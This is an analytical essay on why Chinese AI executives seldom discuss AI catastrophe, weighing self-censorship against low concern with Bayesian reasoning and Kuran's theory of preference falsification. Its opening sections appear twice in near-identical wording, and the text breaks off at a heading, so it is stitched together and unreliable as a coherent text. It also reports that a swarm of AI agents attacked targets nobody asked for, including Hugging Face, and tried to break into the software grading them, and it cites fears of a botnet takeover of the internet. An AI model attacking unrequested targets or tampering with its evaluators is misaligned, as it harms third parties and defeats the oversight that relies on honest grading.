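# Why Chinese AI executives say little about AI catastrophe: constraint or low concern

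## The difference in what American and Chinese executives say

Several heads of leading American AI companies say publicly that advanced AI could escape human control or kill very large numbers of people. Their Chinese counterparts seldom say so, although some of their models have come close to the American ones in ability. Observers disagree about why, with explanations ranging from fear of the Chinese state to disbelief in the danger. The answer matters to any government that hopes to agree on safety rules with China, because executives who are afraid to speak need a different approach from those who are unconvinced.

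### The appeal of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had, he wrote, been advancing far faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had also tried to break into the software that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worries that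 within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He uses "pacing" to mean an approach that would let training continue but give companies time to make their models safe and outsiders time to confirm it. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step of his plan, which is to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

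That last step, worldwide pacing, would "require cooperation with China", according to Amodei, as quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). But he also urged tighter curbs on Chinese model makers to preserve the American lead, and warned that a Chinese advantage could "pose grave danger" to the world, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. A Chinese executive who endorsed the whole essay would have endorsed restrictions on his own company. The contrast in September is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese executives think about the danger itself.

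Amodei's two best-known American rivals backed his call for a slowdown the same day. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) reports support from Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models and who wrote "Dario is right". Altman promised that OpenAI would let in outside evaluators too. Musk's support was narrower. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta kept their distance from the slowdown call.

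The large Chinese developers said almost nothing. Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and Tencent all declined to comment to the American broadcaster CNBC, according to wallstreet-online's *China ignoriert die KI-Warnungen aus den USA*, a German summary of the CNBC report. The Chinese founders who did answer CNBC run smaller firms. One of them, Ray Von of OpenPie, a start-up with money from Tencent, found the publicity "a little exaggerated" (translated from the Swedish in Dagens PS's *Kina tiger om AI-riskerna trots oron från USA:s techbjässar*). Mint, drawing on Bloomberg, reported that senior executives in China's AI sector have "generally not advocated" slowing down as a safety measure. The replies that made headlines came from the Chinese state, whose Foreign Ministry spoke of fearmongering.

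Much the same happened two months later, when Amodei and Altman published new essays on 30 November, both saying that their companies had slowed internal development. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reported rebuttals from a laboratory director and policy scholars at a forum in Hong Kong, but none from a company head. It was an academic forum, so the absence of company heads is only mildly informative.

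### Four terms

In this debate, catastrophic risk means the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. The harm could come from misuse, such as someone building a biological weapon with a model's help, or from the system's own behaviour. Amodei worries about both. In a January 2026 essay, he listed individuals creating bioweapons and AI seizing power among the plausible disasters, according to Semafor's summary, and wrote of casualties "potentially in the millions or more", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

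Many serious worries about AI fall outside this definition. Znews' *Jack Ma cùng dàn 'sếp tổng' Alibaba bất ngờ tụ họp* reported that Alibaba's founder Jack Ma voiced concern to teachers in March 2026, saying that nobody had prepared properly for AI and that many traditional occupations would disappear. He was not talking about catastrophe. A count of Chinese executives who "worry about AI" would include him, so it would do little to explain why they rarely discuss catastrophe.

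Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. If an agent breaks its instructions and engineers then switch it off, they have not lost control, although the incident may be a warning.

AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Some speakers mean more than this. Amodei, for example, expects AI "better than humans at essentially everything". Chinese executives use the term freely, usually to name a goal. Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, said in July 2026 that reaching AGI would take a new type of organisation because traditional structures cannot build such systems, according to Arab48's *مطور "كيمي K3": "أوبن إيه آي" لم تبتكر جديدًا* (2026). So Chinese executives do talk about building powerful AI, even though they say little about what might go wrong.

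Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human involvement. It is a matter of degree, so Amodei can say that it has started while people still run his laboratory. The idea is familiar in China too. According to a summary by Caixin Global (2026), Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, predicted in January that "AI training AI" would become a reality and stressed the need for safety education. Semafor's *Chinese tech firms struggle to keep pace in AI race* (2026) reports that he had left Alibaba by early March.

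### The Chinese developers and who leads them

Chinese companies' models are widely used. Fortune (2026) found that at one point in mid-July 2026, Chinese companies supplied all of the top five models by usage, and six of the top ten, on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many models. None of the nine companies that matter most here is a state-owned enterprise, though local government funds have invested in some of them, including Z.ai.

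- DeepSeek is private. Its founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, built its name on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run. Its R1 model shook stock markets around the world in January 2025, and it previewed a successor, V4, in April 2026, as ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) recounts.
- Z.ai, also called Zhipu, makes the GLM models. Tang Jie founded it, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026. It lost 4.7 billion yuan (about $680 million) in 2025 on revenue of 724 million, by the figures in an earlier article in Fortune (2026).
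- Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, is private, with Alibaba among its backers. Yang Zhilin is founder and chief executive. A recent funding round valued it at about $50 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*.
- MiniMax, under its chief executive Yan Junjie, also joined the Hong Kong exchange in January. It earns most of its revenue outside China. Mint's *China AI Model Stocks’ $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing* describes MiniMax and Z.ai as the only listed Chinese companies whose business is purely AI models.
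- Alibaba, the listed e-commerce and cloud group, makes Qwen. Joe Tsai chairs it and Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming) is chief executive.
- Tencent, listed in Hong Kong, owns the messaging service WeChat and makes the Hunyuan models. Its co-founder Pony Ma leads it; its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, came from OpenAI.
- ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok, runs Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. Liang Rubo is chief executive.
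- Baidu, the listed search company, makes the Ernie models under its co-founder Robin Li.
- Huawei has no listed shares; its employees own it through a union body. It makes AI chips as well as models, and its chairmanship rotates among a few senior executives, one of whom is Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun).

Amodei and Altman are most comparable to the founders of Chinese start-ups, who run companies whose whole business is AI. The chief executives of Alibaba and Tencent have other businesses to discuss, such as shopping, games and cloud services, and a research lead is often the one who talks about the future of AI in any detail. At a summit that Z.ai and Tsinghua University held in Beijing in January 2026, Z.ai and Moonshot sent their founders, while Alibaba and Tencent sent the research leads Lin Junyang and Yao Shunyu.

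### Three kinds of silence

"Chinese executives are silent about catastrophe" can mean that they do not mention it, mention it only in official phrases, or decline to comment when asked. These are worth distinguishing because each supports a different inference.

Chinese executives most often leave catastrophe out altogether, which is also the hardest response to interpret. Joe Tsai spoke at a technology and investment event in Turin in October 2026. He expected AI to be as ordinary a part of business as the internet within five years, put the potential market for raising the productivity of knowledge workers at about $50 trillion, and recommended open-source models to European industry. VietTimes' *5 năm nữa, AI sẽ phổ biến như Internet ngày nay* does not mention catastrophe in its account of the talk, though a newspaper summary can leave remarks out. Because Tsai was forecasting the course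 of AI a month after the slowdown call, the subject was closely related to his talk, and its omission is somewhat informative. An omission would be much less informative at a meeting about schools, like the one where Jack Ma spoke.

Official phrases are also hard to interpret. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI that is "safe and controllable". An executive who repeats that language doesn't say which risk he means, and nobody can tell from the words alone whether he is worried or being polite. "Control" is especially ambiguous. The Standard's *AI trend shifts from simple chat to intelligent agents* reports that Yao Shunyu said at the January summit that business customers fear AI that is "wrong and uncontrollable" more than AI that is slow. He was describing unreliable products, but a reader searching transcripts for "uncontrollable" might wrongly group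 him with Amodei.

Declining to comment seems the most informative of the three, since someone asked the question and got no answer, but I would still be careful about drawing conclusions from it.

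## The difference in what American and Chinese executives say

Several heads of leading American AI companies say publicly that advanced AI could escape human control or kill very large numbers of people. Their Chinese counterparts seldom say so, although some of their models are nearly as capable as the American ones. Observers give conflicting explanations, ranging from fear of the Chinese state to disbelief in the danger. Which explanation is right matters to a government that hopes to agree on safety rules with China, because people who are afraid to speak need a different approach from people who are unconvinced.

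### The appeal of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had also tried to break into the software that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei thinks that within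 six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

By "pacing", he means letting training continue while giving companies time to make their models safe and outsiders time to confirm it. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step of his plan, giving outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

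*Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the last step, worldwide pacing, would "require cooperation with China". But he also urged tighter curbs on Chinese model makers to preserve the American lead, and warned that a Chinese advantage could "pose grave danger" to the world, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. A Chinese executive who endorsed all of these proposals would have endorsed restrictions on his own company, so the September contrast, though it looks striking, is a poor test of what Chinese executives think about the danger itself.

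Two of Amodei's best-known American rivals backed him the same day. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) reports support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and from Elon Musk of xAI, who wrote "Dario is right". Altman promised that OpenAI would let in outside evaluators too. Musk's support was narrower, because he added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia partly disagreed with the three men's appeal (hereafter "the slowdown call"), and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta distanced himself from it, according to *China ignoriert die KI-Warnungen aus den USA*, wallstreet-online's German summary of CNBC reporting.

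The large Chinese developers said almost nothing. CNBC approached Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and Tencent, and none would comment, wallstreet-online reports. The Chinese founders who did answer run smaller firms. Dagens PS's *Kina tiger om AI-riskerna trots oron från USA:s techbjässar* quotes one of them, Ray Von of the Tencent-backed start-up OpenPie, in Swedish as finding the publicity "a little exaggerated". Mint, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that senior executives in China's AI sector have "generally not advocated" slowing down as a safety measure. The most forceful replies came from state media and from the Foreign Ministry, which spoke of fearmongering.

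Much the same happened two months later. Amodei and Altman published new essays on 30 November, and both said that their companies had slowed internal development. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* collected rebuttals from a forum in Hong Kong. They came from a laboratory director and a policy adviser, and none came from a company head. Universities organised the forum, so the absence of company heads is only mildly informative.

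### Four terms

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. The harm may come from misuse, such as someone building a biological weapon with a model's help, or from the system's own behaviour. Amodei worries about both. In a January 2026 essay, he listed individuals creating bioweapons and AI seizing power among the plausible disasters, according to Semafor's summary, and wrote of casualties "potentially in the millions or more", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

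Many serious worries about AI are not about catastrophe as defined here. For example, Alibaba's founder Jack Ma told teachers in March 2026 that nobody had prepared properly for AI and that many traditional occupations would disappear, according to Znews' *Jack Ma cùng dàn 'sếp tổng' Alibaba bất ngờ tụ họp*. Counting remarks like these as concern about catastrophe would overstate how many Chinese executives have expressed it.

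Loss of control means people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. If an agent breaks its instructions and engineers then switch it off, that is not loss of control, although it may be a warning.

AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Speakers differ on how capable it must be. Amodei, who expects AI "better than humans at essentially everything", has in mind something well above that minimum. Chinese executives also use the term, often to name a goal. Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, said in July 2026 that reaching AGI would take a new type of organisation, because traditional structures cannot build such systems, according to Arab48's *مطور "كيمي K3": "أوبن إيه آي" لم تبتكر جديدًا* (2026). So an executive who says little about what might go wrong can still talk at length about building AGI.

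Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human involvement. It happens by degrees, so Amodei can say that it has started even though people still run his laboratory. The idea is familiar in China. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, predicted in January that "AI training AI" would become a reality and stressed the need for safety education, according to a summary by Caixin Global (2026). Semafor's *Chinese tech firms struggle to keep pace in AI race* (2026) reports that he had left Alibaba by early March.

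### The Chinese developers and who leads them

Fortune (2026) found that at one point in mid-July 2026, Chinese companies supplied all of the top five models and six of the top ten on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access many models. None of the nine most important Chinese companies is a state-owned enterprise, though local government funds have invested in some of them, including Z.ai.

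- DeepSeek is private. Its founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, built its name on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run. Its R1 model shook stock markets around the world in January 2025, and it previewed V4 in April 2026, as ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) recounts.
- Z.ai, also called Zhipu, makes the GLM models. Tang Jie founded it, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026. It lost 4.7 billion yuan (about $680 million) in 2025 on revenue of 724 million, by the figures in an earlier article in Fortune (2026).
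- Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, is private, with Alibaba among its backers. Yang Zhilin is founder and chief executive. A recent funding round valued it at about $50 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*.
- MiniMax, under its chief executive Yan Junjie, also went public in January. It earns most of its revenue outside China. Mint's *China AI Model Stocks’ $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing* describes MiniMax and Z.ai as the only listed Chinese companies whose business is purely AI models.
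- Alibaba, the listed e-commerce and cloud group, makes Qwen. Joe Tsai chairs it and Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming) is chief executive.
- Tencent, listed in Hong Kong, owns the messaging service WeChat and makes the Hunyuan models. Its co-founder Pony Ma leads it; its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, came from OpenAI.
- ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok, runs the popular chatbot Doubao. Liang Rubo is chief executive.
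- Baidu, the listed search company, makes the Ernie models under its co-founder Robin Li.
- Huawei has no listed shares; its employees own it through a union body. It makes AI chips as well as models, and its chairmanship rotates among a few senior executives, one of whom is Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun).

The comparison with Amodei and Altman works best for the start-ups, where AI is the whole business. The chief executive of Alibaba or Tencent also has shops, games or cloud contracts to discuss, and a research lead may be the one who talks about the future of AI in any detail. At a summit that Z.ai and Tsinghua University held in Beijing in January 2026, the founders of Z.ai and Moonshot spoke for their companies, while the speakers from Alibaba and Tencent were research leads, Lin Junyang and Yao Shunyu, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

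### Three kinds of silence

Chinese executives described as "silent" about catastrophe may not mention it, may mention it only in official phrases, or may decline to comment when asked. Each behavior supports a different inference.

An executive's silence about catastrophe is hard to interpret. At a technology and investment event in Turin in October 2026, Joe Tsai suggested that within five years AI would be as ordinary a part of business as the internet. He put the potential market around the productivity of knowledge workers at about $50 trillion and recommended open-source models to European industry. *5 năm nữa, AI sẽ phổ biến như Internet ngày nay*, VietTimes' account of the event, does not mention catastrophe. The newspaper may have left out a remark, but Tsai was forecasting the course of AI a month after the slowdown call, so an omission there carries some weight, whereas it would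 carry hardly any at a meeting about schools like the one where Jack Ma spoke.

Official phrases are also hard to interpret. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI that is "safe and controllable", as Dagens PS notes. An executive who repeats that phrase doesn't specify a risk, and nobody can tell from the words alone whether he is worried or being polite. The word "control" is especially ambiguous. At the January summit Yao Shunyu said that companies buying AI fear its being "wrong and uncontrollable" rather than slow, as The Standard's *AI trend shifts from simple chat to intelligent agents* reports. He was talking about what business customers want from a product, but someone searching transcripts for "uncontrollable" could mistake his remark for a concern like Amodei's.

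The five companies' lack of comment in September is weak evidence of whether their executives fear AI. The German wording could mean that a spokesman refused to comment or that nobody answered an email. Two of the five, Z.ai and Moonshot, also did not immediately respond when reporters asked in November about chip curbs and delayed models, according to The Standard's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development, sources say*. A general habit of not answering reporters would explain the September result whether or not anyone at these companies feared AI. People who stay off the record may still have something to say. One Chinese entrepreneur in AI software would talk to Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, only anonymously because the subject was sensitive.

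### What foreign readers miss

Chinese executives may seem quiet about catastrophe partly because not everything they say reaches people outside China. They mostly speak in Chinese, often in very long interviews or at meetings that leave no public record. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, cut the 40-page Chinese transcript of the January summit by half for its English readers. Yang Zhilin explained his thinking on AGI at length to a Chinese outlet, Overseas Unicorn, in February 2024, and foreigners can read it because ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* translated it. His July 2026 interview with the Chinese site GeekPark reached Arabic readers as a few paragraphs of paraphrase, which could easily have left out any remark about danger.

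Translation is mostly from English into Chinese. In *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (2024), Bit Wise, an anonymous specialist on Chinese AI policy, observed that several Chinese outlets quickly translate any interview with someone like Altman, whereas English-speaking audiences seldom engage with the Chinese debate. The occasion was a panel in Beijing that included ByteDance's head of research and discussed whether developers should devote more resources to safety. The English translation appeared six weeks later. Other statements appear in technical papers. Thorbecke, in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, points out that Liang Wenfeng co-authored a DeepSeek paper that calls the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy".

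For these reasons, foreign readers could miss a worried paragraph deep in an interview, but they would be very unlikely to miss a Chinese counterpart to Amodei's essay. Foreign media report much smaller things. An unnamed DeepSeek engineer told Nikkei Asia that he rejected pacing because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, and NDTV Profit relayed the remark to readers in India. Foreign media would have covered a chief executive's support for pacing more widely.

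### The rival explanations

Translation therefore leaves a good deal of the difference unexplained, and observers have proposed several causes.

- Political constraint: executives hold back views they actually have, because they expect punishment for stating them (self-censorship).
- An application-first culture: companies put products, adoption and revenue before the pursuit of ever more general AI, so their leaders have little occasion to discuss where that pursuit might end.
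- Doubt: executives have thought about catastrophe and consider it unlikely or far off.
- Distance from the frontier: executives believe that the danger comes with the most capable models, which American companies have and they do not, as Huawei's Eric Xu has suggested.
- A mixture: several of these causes act together, in proportions that differ from one company or person to the next.

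## How the explanations can be told apart

Chinese executives would say little about catastrophe under any of these explanations, whether they fear punishment, are busy selling software, or think the danger is a fantasy. Their silence therefore hardly helps to choose between the explanations, since an observation favours an explanation only if it is more likely under that explanation than under the others.

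### A worked example

Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, the fact that executives say little about AI catastrophe does little to distinguish constraint from low concern. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Suppose there are only two explanations. Under constraint, executives are worried and afraid to say so. Under low concern, they are not very worried, whether because they doubt the danger, think it belongs to more advanced models or seldom think beyond their products. Start at 50:50, and suppose that silence has a probability of 0.9 under constraint and 0.8 under low concern. Then:

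P(constraint, given silence) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 53%

The silence is very likely under constraint (0.9) but nearly as likely under low concern (0.8), so observing it raises the probability of constraint by only three percentage points. The update depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, here 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125.

A second observation could be that a company runs no tests for catastrophic risks, although the state encourages them. A worried executive would have good reason to run such tests and little to fear from doing so, so we might give their absence a probability of 0.3 under constraint and 0.7 under low concern. This evidence about conduct lowers the odds on constraint to 1.125 × 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.48 to 1, so the probability of constraint falls 20 points, from about 53% to about 33%.

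The nine companies' executives work under the same government and watch one another, so their silences are not independent evidence. After eight silences, the ninth is close to certain under either explanation and adds almost nothing. Multiplying the example's 1.125 by itself nine times would treat the silences as independent and overstate the probability of constraint, putting it at 74%.

Outsiders also usually know only that a company has published no tests, not that it has run none, and a worried but cautious company might publish none either. If the probability of publishing no tests were 0.6 under constraint and 0.8 under low concern, the probability of constraint would fall only from 53% to about 46%. Both explanations can also be partly true, since an executive can be somewhat worried about catastrophe and somewhat afraid to speak about it.

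### Where the predictions differ

Better evidence comes from situations in which the explanations predict different things.

| Evidence | Political constraint | Application-first culture | Doubt | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private talk against public talk | Much more worry in private | Customers and revenue dominate both | The same doubts in both, perhaps more bluntly in private | In both, any worry is about the leading American models |
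| Unpublicised company practice | Quiet testing for catastrophic risks | Tests for whatever customers and regulators demand | Little testing beyond what the state requires | Little testing now, with plans to add it as models improve |
| Speech after the state has endorsed the topic | Executives soon speak up, and in specific terms | Little change apart from official phrases | Little change, or open argument that the danger is exaggerated | Little change until their own models catch up |
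| Speech after leaving office | Warnings from people who gave none before, especially those who leave China | Perhaps more interest, once sales are someone else's job | No change | No change, unless they join a leading laboratory |
| Change as models grow more capable | Worry grows in private while public speech stays the same | Talk turns to whichever failures cost customers money | Little change without a persuasive incident | Concern rises in public and in private |

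A mixture of causes predicts some blend of these, and probably a different blend at each company.

No single row separates all four explanations. Company practice, for example, is good evidence for telling constraint from doubt, but a company that doubts the danger may run the same tests as one that never thinks about it. Former executives are informative only if leaving the job frees them from the pressure, and one who stays in China and hopes to found another company may be no freer than before.

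The row on state endorsement depends on exactly what the state has endorsed. In September 2026, the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 reported the slowdown call and a former Anthropic employee's warning of "AI doomsday risk" to Chinese readers in *三巨头齐踩刹车，AI扩张会减速吗* (2026). That same weekend, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article urging China to speed up work on systems to prevent and control AI's security risks, according to DonanımHaber's *Çin’den yapay zekada yavaşlama çağrılarına yanıt*. The following Monday, the Foreign Ministry rejected the slowdown call.

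Pressure not to raise the subject at all (a topic constraint) therefore looks weak by that date, at least for journalists and ministers. Pressure not to side with Amodei (a position constraint) was probably much stronger. A position constraint can explain why a Chinese executive would not back a slowdown, but it less easily explains why he never mentions catastrophe in any form. Still, he may reasonably think that reporting an American's warning is safer than saying that his own product could be dangerous.

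### Preference falsification

The theory behind comparing private with public talk comes mostly from the economist Timur Kuran. He distinguishes the private preference a person would express without social pressure from the public preference they convey to others. In his book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, quoted in Econlib's *the prevalence of preference falsification*, he defines preference falsification as choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. Kuran (1987) argues in *Chameleon voters and public choice* that people do this when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, so a policy that few people privately want can win strong public support.

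*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) applied the idea to judgments of danger. One of its cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around an old chemical dump. An official there might endorse a report that the dump is a huge threat while knowing of data that make the report suspect. Kuran and Sunstein call this knowledge falsification. The official might also pretend to approve of moving the residents out while privately thinking the plan ludicrous, which is preference falsification.

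Chinese executives could be falsifying their knowledge, their preferences, or both. A founder who expects a loss of control but tells an interviewer that AI is perfectly safe is falsifying knowledge, while one who would welcome a slowdown but publicly opposes it is falsifying a preference. Saying nothing is a milder version of either. Kuran and Sunstein count suppressing a doubt as weak falsification, and they observe that some people keep quiet simply to avoid having to explain themselves.

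If people speak this way, apparent agreement is weak evidence of belief. Some of those who agree may have no view at all, because people will repeat a popular judgment without knowing whether it is true. They don't have to be threatened, either. Kuran and Sunstein describe "reputational insurance", in which an official slants her account of what she knows to guard against pressure that does not yet exist but might appear later. So the lack of any known order to keep quiet about AI catastrophe is only weak evidence against constraint. This also makes constraint hard to refute, so anyone who favours that explanation should say in advance what would count against it.

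Public agreement can even outlast the beliefs that produced it. Duffy and Lafky (2018), in *Living a Lie*, modelled this and tested the model in an experiment. Public support for the old view could continue after most participants had come to hold the former minority opinion, because they did not know they were now the majority. When and how fast public support shifted depended on the rewards for conforming relative to those for speaking truthfully.

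*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses similar reasoning to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone. It argues that people hide their wish for change while the opposition looks weak, so a small increase in the opposition's size can bring down a government that seemed unshakeable. This suggests a further test. If Chinese executives are hiding their worry, a public warning from one prominent founder might lead to several more warnings within weeks, provided that the state did not punish him, but if they are unconcerned, probably no others would follow.

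Kuran and Sunstein accept that a consensus may reveal a good deal about private views if it is both wide and deep, meaning that many people express it with confidence and intensity. A wide but shallow consensus reveals less. The apparent agreement among Chinese executives is very shallow, since most of it consists of not speaking.

None of this shows that the executives are secretly worried, because people who misstate their views can be hiding doubt as easily as fear. The main cases in the 1999 article involve people overstating a danger, though according to a footnote the same process can also dampen concern about very serious dangers. An executive who repeats the state's language about AI risk may privately think the whole subject is nonsense, and so may an American executive whose staff and friends expect him to sound alarmed.

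People can be insincere in private too. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a graduate student who plays down a toxic spill to her sceptical advisers and exaggerates it to reporters eager for a story, believing neither account. A Chinese founder at dinner with a foreign visitor known to worry about AI may also adjust what he says to suit his listener. His remarks would be stronger evidence if they matched what he tells his own engineers, or if he stood to lose something by making them.

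Kuran's work also suggests that constraint can lead to low concern, which makes the two hard to separate. When people stop voicing a doubt, others who rely on public discussion eventually stop having it. In Kuran and Sunstein's words, the "unthinkable ideas" of one period can become the "unthought ideas" of the next. An executive who started his career after people had stopped discussing catastrophe might truthfully say that he has never thought much about it. Every test in the table would classify him as unconcerned, even though political pressure would be part of the reason.

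### Traps in reading the record

Scientists are easier to quote than executives, and the two are easily confused. The "Chinese leaders" in The Free Press Journal's headline about the Hong Kong forum included Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. He said that "development is paramount". Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University who moderated the session, warned that even the top developers may be unable to predict when a model will exceed its limits. Chinese companies would seem dismissive or worried depending on which man a reader took to represent the industry, but neither was speaking for a company with investors or customers to satisfy. Research leads such as Tencent's Yao Shunyu fall somewhere in between, and it is safer to count them separately from chief executives.

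Official phrases are hard to interpret. Chen Yixin's article called for the "healthy and orderly" development of AI and complained that some countries invoke national security to restrict others' access to advanced technology, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*. An executive who borrows the phrase could be agreeing with the concern about safety or with the complaint about restrictions. He may still be sincerely worried, since official language might well be the safest way to raise the subject. He would give stronger evidence of concern by saying something that politeness did not require, such as describing a particular way a model might escape control or naming a test result that would make his company hold back a release.

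In the aftermath of September 2026, refusing to endorse the slowdown did not necessarily mean denying the risk. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the curbs on China in Amodei's essay included an end to sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Those curbs gave a Chinese chief executive ample reason to keep away from the essay, even if he agreed with everything it said about runaway agents. The DeepSeek engineer who distrusted Anthropic and OpenAI also did not deny that AI is dangerous, at least in the remark that NDTV Profit relayed.

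Some people who rejected the slowdown accepted part of the worry behind it. Gao Wen opposed curbing progress over any single concern, but he wanted restrictions on systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Those risks are fairly close to what people worried about a loss of control fear. Even the state-run Global Times, which accused the American executives of trying to protect their market dominance, acknowledged "legitimate safety concerns around AI" in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026).

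Outright denial sounds different. The clearest example that month came from Donald Trump, who told a Los Angeles audience by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over" and called the whole thing a hoax, according to Global Times' *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (2026), citing NBC News. China's Foreign Ministry came closer to denial than Gao did when it accused American AI executives of spreading "threat narratives". But the ministry was speaking for the state, so its words are better evidence of what a Chinese executive could safely say that week than of what he believed.

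## Political constraint and self-censorship

The political-constraint explanation rests on three premises:

1. Executives expect to pay for departing from the official line.
2. A warning about catastrophe departs from that line.
3. Executives would give such warnings if they felt free to.

The self-censorship explanation requires all three conditions. An executive can fear the state and still have no warning to give, in which case fear doesn't explain his silence.

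### What the state can do to an AI company

Chinese AI companies need the state's cooperation at several points. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, a company that offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The regulator can therefore delay a product by withholding approval. Companies had already held chatbots back for months that year while the CAC finished writing the rules, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

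State-backed funds also hold 1% stakes, known as golden shares, in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. These stakes can carry a board seat and influence over content. A company that wants to sell shares in Hong Kong or New York must file its plans with the China Securities Regulatory Commission, so officials can delay funding it may need to train its next model.

In October 2020 Jack Ma told a conference in Shanghai that China's financial regulators were stifling innovation. Within two weeks the authorities had halted the stock-market listing of his financial company, Ant Group, which was about to raise more than $30 billion. The case is usually taken to show that a founder who criticises regulators in public puts his business at risk. However, Ma was attacking rules that officials were defending, and an executive can warn about AI without doing that.

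These powers are enough to make an executive careful, even if nobody threatens him. Officials can also use them to reward people for speaking. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum that Stanford's DigiChina project published on a July 2026 conference in Shanghai, the policy researcher Samm Sacks described officials on stage giving guidance that companies "will interpret and may benefit from aligning with". If officials were signalling that safety mattered, a company that wanted to please them had reason to talk about safety more.

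Some warnings would hurt an executive's company whatever officials thought about AI catastrophe. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the same forum, expects more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. An executive who called his company's next model dangerous would give the regulator a reason to block it. That could explain why he says nothing alarming about his products, but it would not stop him from talking about the dangers of AI in general.

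### Officials discuss loss of control openly

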